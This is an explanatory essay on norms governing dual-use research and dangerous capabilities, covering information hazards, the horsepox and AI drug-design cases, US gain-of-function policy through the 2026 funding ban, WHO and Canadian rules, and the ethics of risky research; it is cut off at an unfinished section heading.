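# Norms for research on catastrophic risks and dangerous capabilities

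## What counts as dangerous research, and what has to be decided about it

Research on catastrophic risks concerns events that could kill or injure very large numbers of people, such as pandemics, attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and the misuse or failure of powerful AI systems. It usually aims to prevent these events, but some of it produces knowledge, materials or tools that would also help someone cause one, and some creates a new hazard inside the laboratory. Governments, funders, journals and scientists have developed norms for this work. Some are laws, some are funding conditions, and others are little more than professional habits.

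Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses software to design molecules that might treat disease, and had used it to look for drugs of the type that help people with Alzheimer's. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tried using it to design toxic molecules. Overnight the program produced 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown compounds predicted to be more toxic than VX. Ekins and Urbina did not narrow down the list or test any of the molecules, but according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line merely by running the program.

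The episode contains three decisions: whether to do the work at all, under what safeguards to do it, and what to publish. The second covers who has to agree beforehand, who can see the results, and where the work stops. The company chose its own stopping point, and the outside checks that Ekins lists in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* all concern the manuscript. The conference's hosts approved it, the company left out details of its approach, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins credits publication with drawing people into discussion of the problem, but also asks whether any of it should have happened.

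The timing of these decisions matters a good deal. Once the results exist, the only decision left is whether to publish them, and it falls to people whose careers reward publishing. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, therefore want scientists to anticipate the hazard before they begin, though they concede that in many cases nobody could have foreseen it. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that no international standard exists for comparing the risks and benefits of such research.

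### The kinds of research

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) adds to this definition that the researchers work for peaceful purposes and that the misuse would be intentional. The definition covers a great deal of biology. Even explaining how a common medicine works might help someone trying to defeat it, and Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone could clearly separate the dangerous part from the rest.

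The term "dual-use research of concern" is meant to mark off a narrower class of dual-use research, which US policy singled out for review from 2012. WHO applies the term to research that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on dual-use research across disciplines, reports a different criterion from the US government's biosecurity advisory board, that the work would be especially harmful if misapplied. A finding could rank high on ease of misuse and low on severity, or the reverse.

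Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the term includes giving any microbe a useful trait, so it poorly describes the research people fear. WHO limits its concern to work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The US government uses its own narrower term, "dangerous gain-of-function research", for the category it barred from federal funding in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

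With AI systems, the concern is usually a capability rather than a project. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons development, and it can arise without anyone intending it. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a model that designs therapeutic antibodies against influenza but could equally help someone improve the virus. Testing whether a system has such an ability means trying to bring it out, so the test is itself research that someone has to decide about.

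Two more terms describe defensive work. Protective research covers detection, vaccines, safeguards and repair, and aims to reduce harm without creating the threat. Threat characterisation studies a weapon or hazard, sometimes by making part of it, in order to defend against it. The distinction is useful but hard to maintain. Even detection can depend on threat characterisation, because a surveillance system has to know what to look for. Supporters of the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible defended them partly by arguing that the results showed which mutations to watch for. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a 2005 study of a toxin attack on the milk supply. The researchers meant to show how to protect the supply, but critics saw a description of how to poison it.

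The synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is a borderline case between protective and dangerous research. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans explain that they built the virus from synthetic DNA at the University of Alberta in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine, since historical evidence suggested that the early vaccines came from horses. They also say outright that any method able to assemble horsepox could be used to construct the smallpox virus, whose known stocks survive only at two secure sites, one in Russia and one in the United States. The project's aim was protective, but its results were at least partly not, so a project's aim tells a reviewer rather little. WHO seems to agree. Its framework never mentions research for biological defence, but under its 2026 guidance the same checks apply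 to that research.

### Information hazards

What worried people about horsepox was a paper and not a virus. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplied the vocabulary for this. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or the possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can do plenty of damage too, but he sets it aside. (His usage departs from WHO's, incidentally. For WHO a hazard is only a potential source of harm, and becomes a risk once one takes likelihood and consequences into account. Bostrom's hazards are risks by definition.)

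Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information can be dangerous, three of which matter most for research. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the detail. The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb was enough to set a capable physicist to work, and a rival who sees that something is possible learns that the effort may pay off. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. Attackers have countless ways of doing harm to search through, and public discussion of the worst ones shortens the search. According to Lewis and colleagues, for example, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

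These modes explain why withholding often works only in part. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals limited the data hazard by keeping back details of its approach. But every reader of the journal still got the idea, and the work later drew attention through newspaper coverage around the world and invitations from several governments' agencies. Suppression would not necessarily have worked better, at least once people had heard of the work. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having.

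Bostrom catalogues the harms that information can cause. He does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, which he says anyone would have to do before drawing conclusions for policy. This is easy to forget when people cite him as a reason for silence. Showing that a paper falls under one of his headings establishes only that there is a potential harm to weigh. Bostrom even allows that studying catastrophic risks might do more harm than good, though he would like to believe the opposite.

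### Accident and misuse

Risky research can cause harm through accident or misuse. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a worker catches the virus she studies or the virus escapes from the building. In misuse, somebody deliberately uses the results to harm people. Assembling the horsepox virus carried very little risk of an accident. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) states that nobody disputes that the assembly was physically harmless, and that the danger lies in disclosure. A laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious risks both accident and misuse.

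Laboratory accidents and the misuse of published methods call for different remedies and pose risks over different time scales. Sealed rooms and trained staff guard against accidents but can't prevent someone from misusing a published method. Withholding the method could reduce that risk, but it wouldn't make the laboratory work safer. Destroying the stocks ends the danger that they will escape, whereas a published method remains available. WHO uses "biosafety" for containment against accidental exposure and release, and "biosecurity" for protection against theft, unauthorised access and misuse. It treats the oversight of dual-use research as an additional task. When someone argues that a project is safe, others should therefore ask which danger they mean. Noyce and Evans point to strict safety and security protocols, institutional approvals, a legal review and an evaluation of their paper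 by four Canadian federal agencies. Only some of these measures address the risk that a stranger might misuse the paper ten years later.

### Why openness against secrecy is too simple

People tend to argue about publication as a choice between openness, which speeds up science, and secrecy, which keeps others safe. American policy has reinforced this. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left researchers with either open publication or formal classification, and journals have almost always published worrying manuscripts in full.

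Lewis and colleagues object that the danger depends on more than the information itself, including who could use it. Only something like a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, while one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The same biological fact might be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government but useless to a would-be terrorist.

Whether a finding is dangerous to publish also depends on what the likely attackers already know. If they are few and highly skilled, an easily discovered fact can circulate freely, because they have it or soon will, and defenders benefit from seeing it. If they are many and unskilled, publishing the same fact may be a mistake, because most of them would not have found it on their own. The two most common defences of publication, "it was already public" and "anyone could have worked it out", are therefore good arguments when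 the likely attackers are few and skilled but weak ones when they are many and unskilled.

The danger also depends on what potential misusers lack. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which each piece matters less when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece matters most. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. Much of the dispute over horsepox was about this. The journal's dual-use committee found that the study used known methods and gave no new information specifically enabling someone to make smallpox, according to a statement quoted in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). Noyce and Evans stress the advanced training, insider knowledge and infrastructure that the work requires.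 In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) likewise judged that the synthesis would remain technically hard even after publication, and that this limits misuse by some types of actor.

"Some types" is an important qualification. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* sorts the possible misusers of chemical design software into laypeople with consumer goods, committed small groups with some equipment, and states. Its example of the middle group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Removing dangerous data from public collections might hinder the layperson or the small group, but a state could rebuild the data. What each group can do also changes over time. Noyce and Evans themselves report that the cost of synthesising genes fell about 250-fold in ten years, so an obstacle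 that reassures a committee today may disappear while the published paper remains available.

Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment, but this also kept other groups from working on one. When other laboratories did obtain the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues advise that doubt about the size of a hazard should normally count in favour of caution. This case, which they use as an example, is somewhat at odds with that advice, because withholding the sequence made the reported danger harder to check.

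Their alternative is to ask which form of disclosure helps defenders most relative to attackers, which allows for options between full publication and secrecy. The main one is managed access, which releases sensitive data, methods or models only to vetted users. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends platforms with tiers of access and a record of who viewed what. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors proposed something similar for drug-design software, with waiting lists and credential checks. Someone still has to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and vetting offers little protection against an insider. The larger difficulty is that the whole approach requires a good understanding of one's adversaries, which a university committee is unlikely to have.

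### What different kinds of evidence can show

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an article on computational drug design, notes that the drug-design demonstration that caused alarm showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not how toxic the molecules really were, since nobody had made any of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, theoretical possibilities had repeatedly failed in practice.

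Other kinds of evidence also have gaps. A formal model of who acts and who gains from disclosure shows what follows if, say, attackers are numerous and poorly informed, but not whether they are. Case histories describe real people and real consequences, but only in cases that became public. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly hazardous result, which a history of published controversies would miss. Case histories also cannot show what would have happened if a journal had decided the other way.

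Estimates of the danger from research itself extrapolate from events that people can count, such as laboratory infections, to a pandemic that has not occurred, so they depend heavily on the assumptions connecting the two. Experiments can address misuse more directly by measuring uplift, which is how much a tool or piece of information raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline, such as an internet search. Because it would be unethical to have anyone carry out the harmful task, experimenters often use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. They must then argue that success at the proxy predicts success at the harmful task.

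A test of an AI system can prove that the system did something under particular conditions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system can't do it, because a more skilful tester might have got it to succeed. Review records show what a committee saw and decided, but not what harm, if any, its decision prevented. Sometimes the public cannot inspect the evidence. The reviewers of the drug-design paper had access to details of the method that its readers did not, so readers have to take part of the result on trust.

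## The rules for high-risk biology, from Asilomar to the 2026 funding ban

Biologists wrote the first modern rules for risky experiments themselves. In 1974 a group around the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another, until someone had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the voluntary moratorium with graded containment. The riskier an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and a few experiments still had to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976.

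Laboratories must follow those guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, not under criminal law, and American rules for high-risk biology have mostly worked that way ever since. Asilomar dealt only with accidents, because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. To address misuse, the United States relied for decades on the 1985 presidential directive, which presumed that fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it.

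### Review policies from 2004 to 2024

After the anthrax letters of 2001, a committee of the US National Academies under the geneticist Gerald Fink looked for something between open publication and classification. Its 2004 report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that should be reviewed before they began. They would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it easier to transmit, change its range of hosts, help it escape detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The government set up an advisory board but did not require such review until 2012.

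The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments led to a March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded on fifteen agents and toxins for seven kinds of outcome, similar to those in the Fink report. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a review could lead to a plan to reduce the risk or, if milder measures fell short, to classification of the research or an end to its funding. A companion policy of September 2014 made institutions responsible for the initial check. Federally funded researchers working with any of the fifteen agents and toxins would have to alert their own institution to potential problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

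Less than a month later, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for deciding, project by project, whether to fund work that could produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klotz and Koblentz called the framework's principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

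In May 2024 the government merged its two overlapping systems, one for a list of agents and one for potential pandemic pathogens, into a single policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, although the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

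Institutions were ready to start applying the 2024 policy on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be replaced within 120 days and for federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" to be suspended in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for such research (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June, it began to terminate support for existing projects (NIH, 2025). The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

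### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defines by a test in two parts. The project must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent:

1. making its harmful consequences worse;
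2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or the effectiveness of immunisation against it;
3. making it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

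Besides achieving one of the seven outcomes, the project must be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report. They follow the outcomes in the 2012 policy even more closely. For years they were used to pick out projects for review, but now they form half of a ban. The other half has to narrow the ban considerably, because the outcomes alone cover a lot of ordinary biology. For example, researchers routinely mark bacteria, including some that cause disease, with a gene for antibiotic resistance. If doctors use that antibiotic, the marking arguably counts as the third outcome. The term "biological agent" hardly narrows the ban, since it includes microorganisms that can harm any living thing or spoil food, water or equipment.

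Ordinary work of this kind falls outside the ban only because nobody expects it to have grave consequences. The government describes these as substantial negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and lost assets or trade in an important farm commodity, so the consequences can count even if nobody falls ill. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, financial loss or probability.

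The role of benefits is also unclear. A footnote to the definition recommends weighing any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. That might mean that a sufficiently useful experiment is not DGOF, or only that reviewers should keep its uses in mind. The opening pages support both readings, since they state that some research should never go ahead but also promise that the development of essential medical products may continue.

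The government may still fund "potential DGOF research", the neighbouring category, after review. Both categories involve the same possible outcomes and consequences, but a project falls under the ban if it carries a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, and under review if it only has the potential for one. Potential means that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The government does not define substantial risk. A virologist can therefore work out roughly when her project needs review, but not when it becomes ineligible for federal money.

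#### Information hazards, mirror organisms and computation

The negative consequences may include an information hazard. Under this wording, the ban could cover a physically harmless experiment because of what its publication would teach people. The assembly of horsepox is a possible example. Earlier policies on dual-use research also aimed at the misuse of knowledge, but this one counts information hazards among the consequences that can make a project unfundable. It does not define the term or suggest how to judge the size of such a hazard. Applicants must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks alongside biological ones, but the policy does not explain those words either.

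Under another footnote, the first outcome includes the creation of mirror organisms. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and scientists warned in 2024 that they might evade immune defences. Nobody has made one, so a list of known pathogens could not have included them. The footnote mentions only their creation, which leaves open how reviewers should treat early steps towards it.

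The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign partners. Without such partners, a group may develop models or software and even use them to design novel biological agents. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. This is hard to square with the concern about information hazards, because a good enough design for a dangerous virus would itself be an information hazard. The text gives no reason for the exemption, which may be meant to spare a very large amount of harmless modelling. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

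The policy also restricts what it calls international research of concern. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by institutions or individuals on a list that the government is to maintain. In other foreign countries, if the research could threaten health or security and the country's oversight is inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it before funding the work. These restrictions depend partly on where the work happens and who does it, so they can apply to a project that involves no gain of function.

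### One proposal, from attestation to audit

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH money to study how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals, in the hope of improving vaccines. Before she applies, she has to decide whether the project is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. She can't get federal money for DGOF research. If the project is neither, her application proceeds much like any other. She thinks it may be potential DGOF research.

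She must now work with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to judge the work and no conflict of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents and members of the existing biosafety committee. She and the committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, and a university official responsible for DGOF matters certifies the application under penalty of law. NIH then checks her attestation, and must also look for risky projects that applicants failed to flag.

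Most of the paperwork is required only if NIH is considering the project for funding. The virologist and the committee must then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan describes changes that will keep the experiments from becoming DGOF research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and its materials, and a warning to journals before she submits a manuscript. Under the definition, a mitigation plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research, but other passages describe how scientists should conduct such research once it has won funding after review. Agencies will have to decide whether the plan must eliminate the potential for DGOF research or only control it.

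NIH sends the file to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are officials and specialists in fields that range from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. The panel is independent of the applicant and her university, but the funding agencies set it up and federal officials sit on it. It should answer within 90 days where practicable. Expedited reviews, for emergencies and matters critical to national security, have a 30-day limit. The panel makes a recommendation, and NIH makes the decision.

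If NIH approves the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the risk grows, she has to stop and consult the committee and NIH. If the work may have become DGOF research, she must halt it immediately and notify both within 24 hours. The provisions on publication are much weaker. She describes her precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks her to, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. NIH can require measures to limit the spread of information as a condition of the grant, but the government makes most of its decisions before the work starts and largely leaves the choice of what to publish to the authors and the journal.

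Suppose she had answered "neither". The review body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of such negative attestations each year, with no required minimum. If she deliberately gave a false answer, or failed to recognise and report DGOF research that emerged unexpectedly, she could lose her current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat her violation as the university's too. Mondaq also points to possible liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government, because each recipient must accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay.

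Scientists can be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous gain-of-function research, and the definition is vague, so they have a reason to declare too much or to choose a safer topic. Unnecessary declarations would take up reviewers' time, but they would be visible. Nobody records the proposals that scientists decide not to write, so the move to safer topics could be large and nobody could measure it.

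### From lists of pathogens to judgement of risk

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, a researcher could quickly settle the first question by checking whether her microbe was on the list. The list included Ebola and avian influenza but no coronavirus, so even dangerous coronavirus experiments fell outside the policies. The pause and the 2017 framework filled part of that gap, and the 2024 policy went further. The 2026 policy drops the list as the basis for oversight. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of research societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to an approach centred on potential consequences.

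The new approach covers obscure viruses that an experiment makes dangerous, as well as organisms that don't exist yet. But institutions have to examine all their life sciences research, including projects nobody suspected of being risky, and two competent committees may classify the same experiment differently. Lipsitch wants strict control and had welcomed the 2024 rules for their clarity, but he now thinks implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

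One remedy is to give judgements of risk some of the certainty that a list provides. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with objective, defined criteria for DGOF research that both experts and AI systems could apply. Committees would probably agree more often with such criteria, but the accuracy of their decisions would depend on how well the criteria match the actual danger. Precise criteria may also miss the unforeseen cases that led the government to abandon lists.

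### The argument over the ban

The government argues that the worst experiments should be banned rather than reviewed, because their benefits can never justify their risks and a review committee might still approve them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could significantly endanger American lives. The policy asserts that the risks of some experiments clearly can't be justified, but it doesn't estimate those risks or name a past experiment that it would have banned.

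Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology, welcomes the policy and thinks it rules out both the H5N1 transmissibility experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. He may well be right about those, but he writes as though anything in the seven categories is now forbidden, which overlooks the requirement of serious societal consequences. If an expert who supports the policy can read it that broadly, cautious university lawyers may too.

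In a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting the research down would impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. That would reduce accidents but do little to prevent misuse of the results, which the policy also targets.

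The complaint about breadth is stronger, and experts had raised it when the executive order appeared in May 2025. Several told Science that the order's vague wording could curtail studies with modest risks and high potential benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. The 2026 policy partly addresses this concern by defining "societal consequences" and setting up a process for handling uncertain cases. But it doesn't define the threshold for the ban itself, where vagueness did the most harm.

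Other critics object that the ban covers too little, because it applies only to federally funded research. A university that receives federal money must check its privately funded projects for DGOF research and report what it finds to its main federal funder every year, but the policy doesn't forbid that research. For a company with no federal funding, equivalent oversight is only "strongly encouraged", although ignoring the advice may count against it if it later seeks federal money or contracts. Private funding doesn't make a dangerous virus safer, so this limit is hard to defend on grounds of risk, but there is a legal reason for it. The government concedes that stopping all DGOF research by American entities would require further legislation, and has left the options to a working group (Jones Day, 2026). Federal law on select agents does apply to private laboratories, but it covers only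 a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

### What was in force by December 2026

The prohibition and the executive order's suspension of potential DGOF research were in force, but the process for approving suspended projects was incomplete. The policy allowed 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. The deadline for agency guidance is less clear. The opening section gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions, while a later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions.

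These figures are consistent if there are two sets of guidance, one with internal rules for each agency and one with instructions for universities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120 days. It says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. A laboratory with a frozen project would wait two months longer under one reading than under the other. Some projects might have to wait until January anyway, because universities have 180 days to set up their own review committees and no potential DGOF proposal can proceed without one.

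In late November 2026, a week after the 120-day deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still placed the policy among future developments. It reported that potential DGOF research remained paused until NIH established its requirements, and it did not mention a working review body. A panel could exist without appearing on one institution's list. But at the start of December, most likely the ban applied, the pause continued, and no project could yet complete the review needed to resume. Given how late the policy itself was, further delay wouldn't be surprising.

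The rules against accidents were also changing. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines that descend from Asilomar. Those guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, so a laboratory that handles an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, and toxins, and it promises less bureaucracy for low-risk research. The draft would also cover every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that institutions would have to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment, including potential exposures. Comments closed on 19 October, but Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a draft in late November, so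 the older guidelines remained in force.

The executive order had also required new rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. NIH issued its guidance in November, but researchers it funds have until July 2027 to start buying only from suppliers that comply.

### WHO's framework and Canada's licences

WHO's 2022 framework has a wider scope than the American policy but far less force. It offers governments, institutions, funders, publishers and individual scientists principles and practical tools for dealing with accidents, security and dual-use research together. It does not forbid any experiment. Countries can adopt, adapt or ignore it, which probably helps explain why so many could accept it. In November 2026, *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) still described oversight around the world as "overwhelmingly national and fragmented", and noted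 that negotiators in Geneva had yet to work out the details of the biosecurity language in their talks on sharing pathogens. The American restrictions on research abroad partly substitute for international rules, because they apply American standards to any laboratory that wants American money.

Under Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, anyone who works with microbes that commonly cause human disease generally needs a federal licence, whoever funds the work. The Act therefore covers privately funded research, which American critics complain that US rules miss. Applicants who intend to do research must explain how they will manage the risks to safety and security, including those of dual-use work, and violations of the Act can lead to fines or prison. Someone must still decide whether a particular experiment should go ahead, and the Act did not prevent the synthesis of horsepox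 in Alberta, which had a private sponsor and institutional approval.

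## Ethical arguments for and against doing the research

People deciding whether to allow a risky experiment face what ethicists call the dual-use dilemma. *Consent and its discontents*, which draws on the philosophers Miller and Selgelid, explains that it is often unclear how to prevent the misuse of such research without giving up its benefits. Douglas and Savulescu (2010), in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*, imagine a scientist who discovers a cheap way to make medically useful viruses on outdated machines. Publishing the method could bring treatments to poor countries, but every major army and terrorist group has access to the same machines.

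Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, states the conditions more exactly. Someone must be choosing whether to pursue a project or policy that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge, others must be able to use that knowledge in morally good or bad ways, and the risk of bad use must be serious enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead. The last condition excludes most cases, since few findings leave a conscientious person in doubt. The person choosing could be a scientist, an editor, a funder or a minister.

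The dilemma concerns only misuse, but the risk of an accident also raises moral problems. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned during the funding pause, considers both dangers. It places experiments on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable, using eight considerations that include the importance of the question, fairness and democratic control.

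### Free inquiry and the value of knowledge

The argument from freedom is that scientists have a right to choose their own questions and that stopping an experiment because a stranger might misuse the results violates that right, so governments should let the experiment go ahead.

Douglas points out that such a right tells the government what to do but not the scientist. A researcher with no legal obstacle in her way still has to decide whether to use her freedom. A defender can reply that the argument was only ever about coercion, which is fair, but then its strength depends on how coercive the measure is. Selgelid thinks censorship needs stronger grounds than a refusal to fund, because a government that withholds a grant doesn't directly interfere with academic freedom or freedom of speech. On that view the American ban on federal funding is easier to defend than a ban on the research itself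 would be. (Where only the government can afford the laboratory, the difference may not amount to much.)

Selgelid also draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) for the view that, in a democracy, policy on this research should reflect citizens' values as far as possible. If so, a scientist's preference for a question isn't enough to justify exposing the public to the risk of answering it. But if the choice is left to others, somebody has to decide what people ought not to find out. *Whose ethics of knowledge?* (2012), a response to Douglas and Savulescu, warns that putting an "ethics of knowledge" into practice could be as alarming as the misuse it is meant to prevent.

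Others defend the research on the grounds that knowledge is good in itself. On this view, an experiment that would produce knowledge is justified whatever anyone does with the results. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project, came close to this view when he said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they succeed.

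The conclusion doesn't follow unless the value of knowledge outweighs every possible harm. Douglas notes that giving knowledge this much weight would also have odd results outside research, since governments could fund schools and hospitals only to the extent that they helped science. Douglas and Savulescu ask readers to imagine knowledge that made it cheap and easy to destroy humanity. Surely its value as knowledge would not justify finding it.

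Knowledge may still have value that a tally of lives saved and lost would leave out. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, recount how experiments that gave cells or microbes new functions helped establish that genes consist of DNA and clarified the role of certain genes in cancer. These examples show that the method is powerful, but not that anyone needs to apply it to a potential pandemic virus, where the danger is far greater.

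### Knowing a threat in order to defend against it

Supporters of risky research more often appeal to protection than to knowledge for its own sake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Defenders can't prepare properly for a threat they don't understand.
2. The experiment would give them understanding they lack.
3. They would use it to prevent more harm than the experiment risks.
4. So the experiment should go ahead.

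Some dangerous findings seem to have helped defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations found that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought their paper helped defenders because it suggested that a vaccine alone might not stop a modified smallpox virus, and it prompted work on drugs.

The third premise is the weakest. Selgelid reviews the doubts about the H5N1 experiments: the strain that eventually causes a pandemic may differ from the one in the laboratory, surveillance may be too poor to spot it in time, and manufacturers are unlikely to stockpile a vaccine against a strain that has not yet appeared. In *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022) complain that nobody has adequately verified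 the benefits of this kind of work.

Critics doubted the benefits of the research because results in ferrets may not carry over to humans. Imperiale and Casadevall, who defended the research, replied that if so, there is also less reason to fear the virus. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the more practical objections about weak surveillance and missing vaccines, because these reduce the benefits without making the virus any less dangerous.

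It also matters who judges the second premise, that defenders lack the understanding in question. *Commentary on 'Biodefence and the production of knowledge'* accepts Buchanan and Kelley's criticism of American biodefence institutions and of the sense of imminent threat behind the rush to fund them, though it says the two authors misrepresent earlier scholarship. An institution whose budget grows with the threat is a poor judge of how much more it needs to know. But Melin (2021), in *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics*, observes that people may have scientific and financial motives to understate the risk of bioterrorism as well as to exaggerate it.

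### Others will do it anyway

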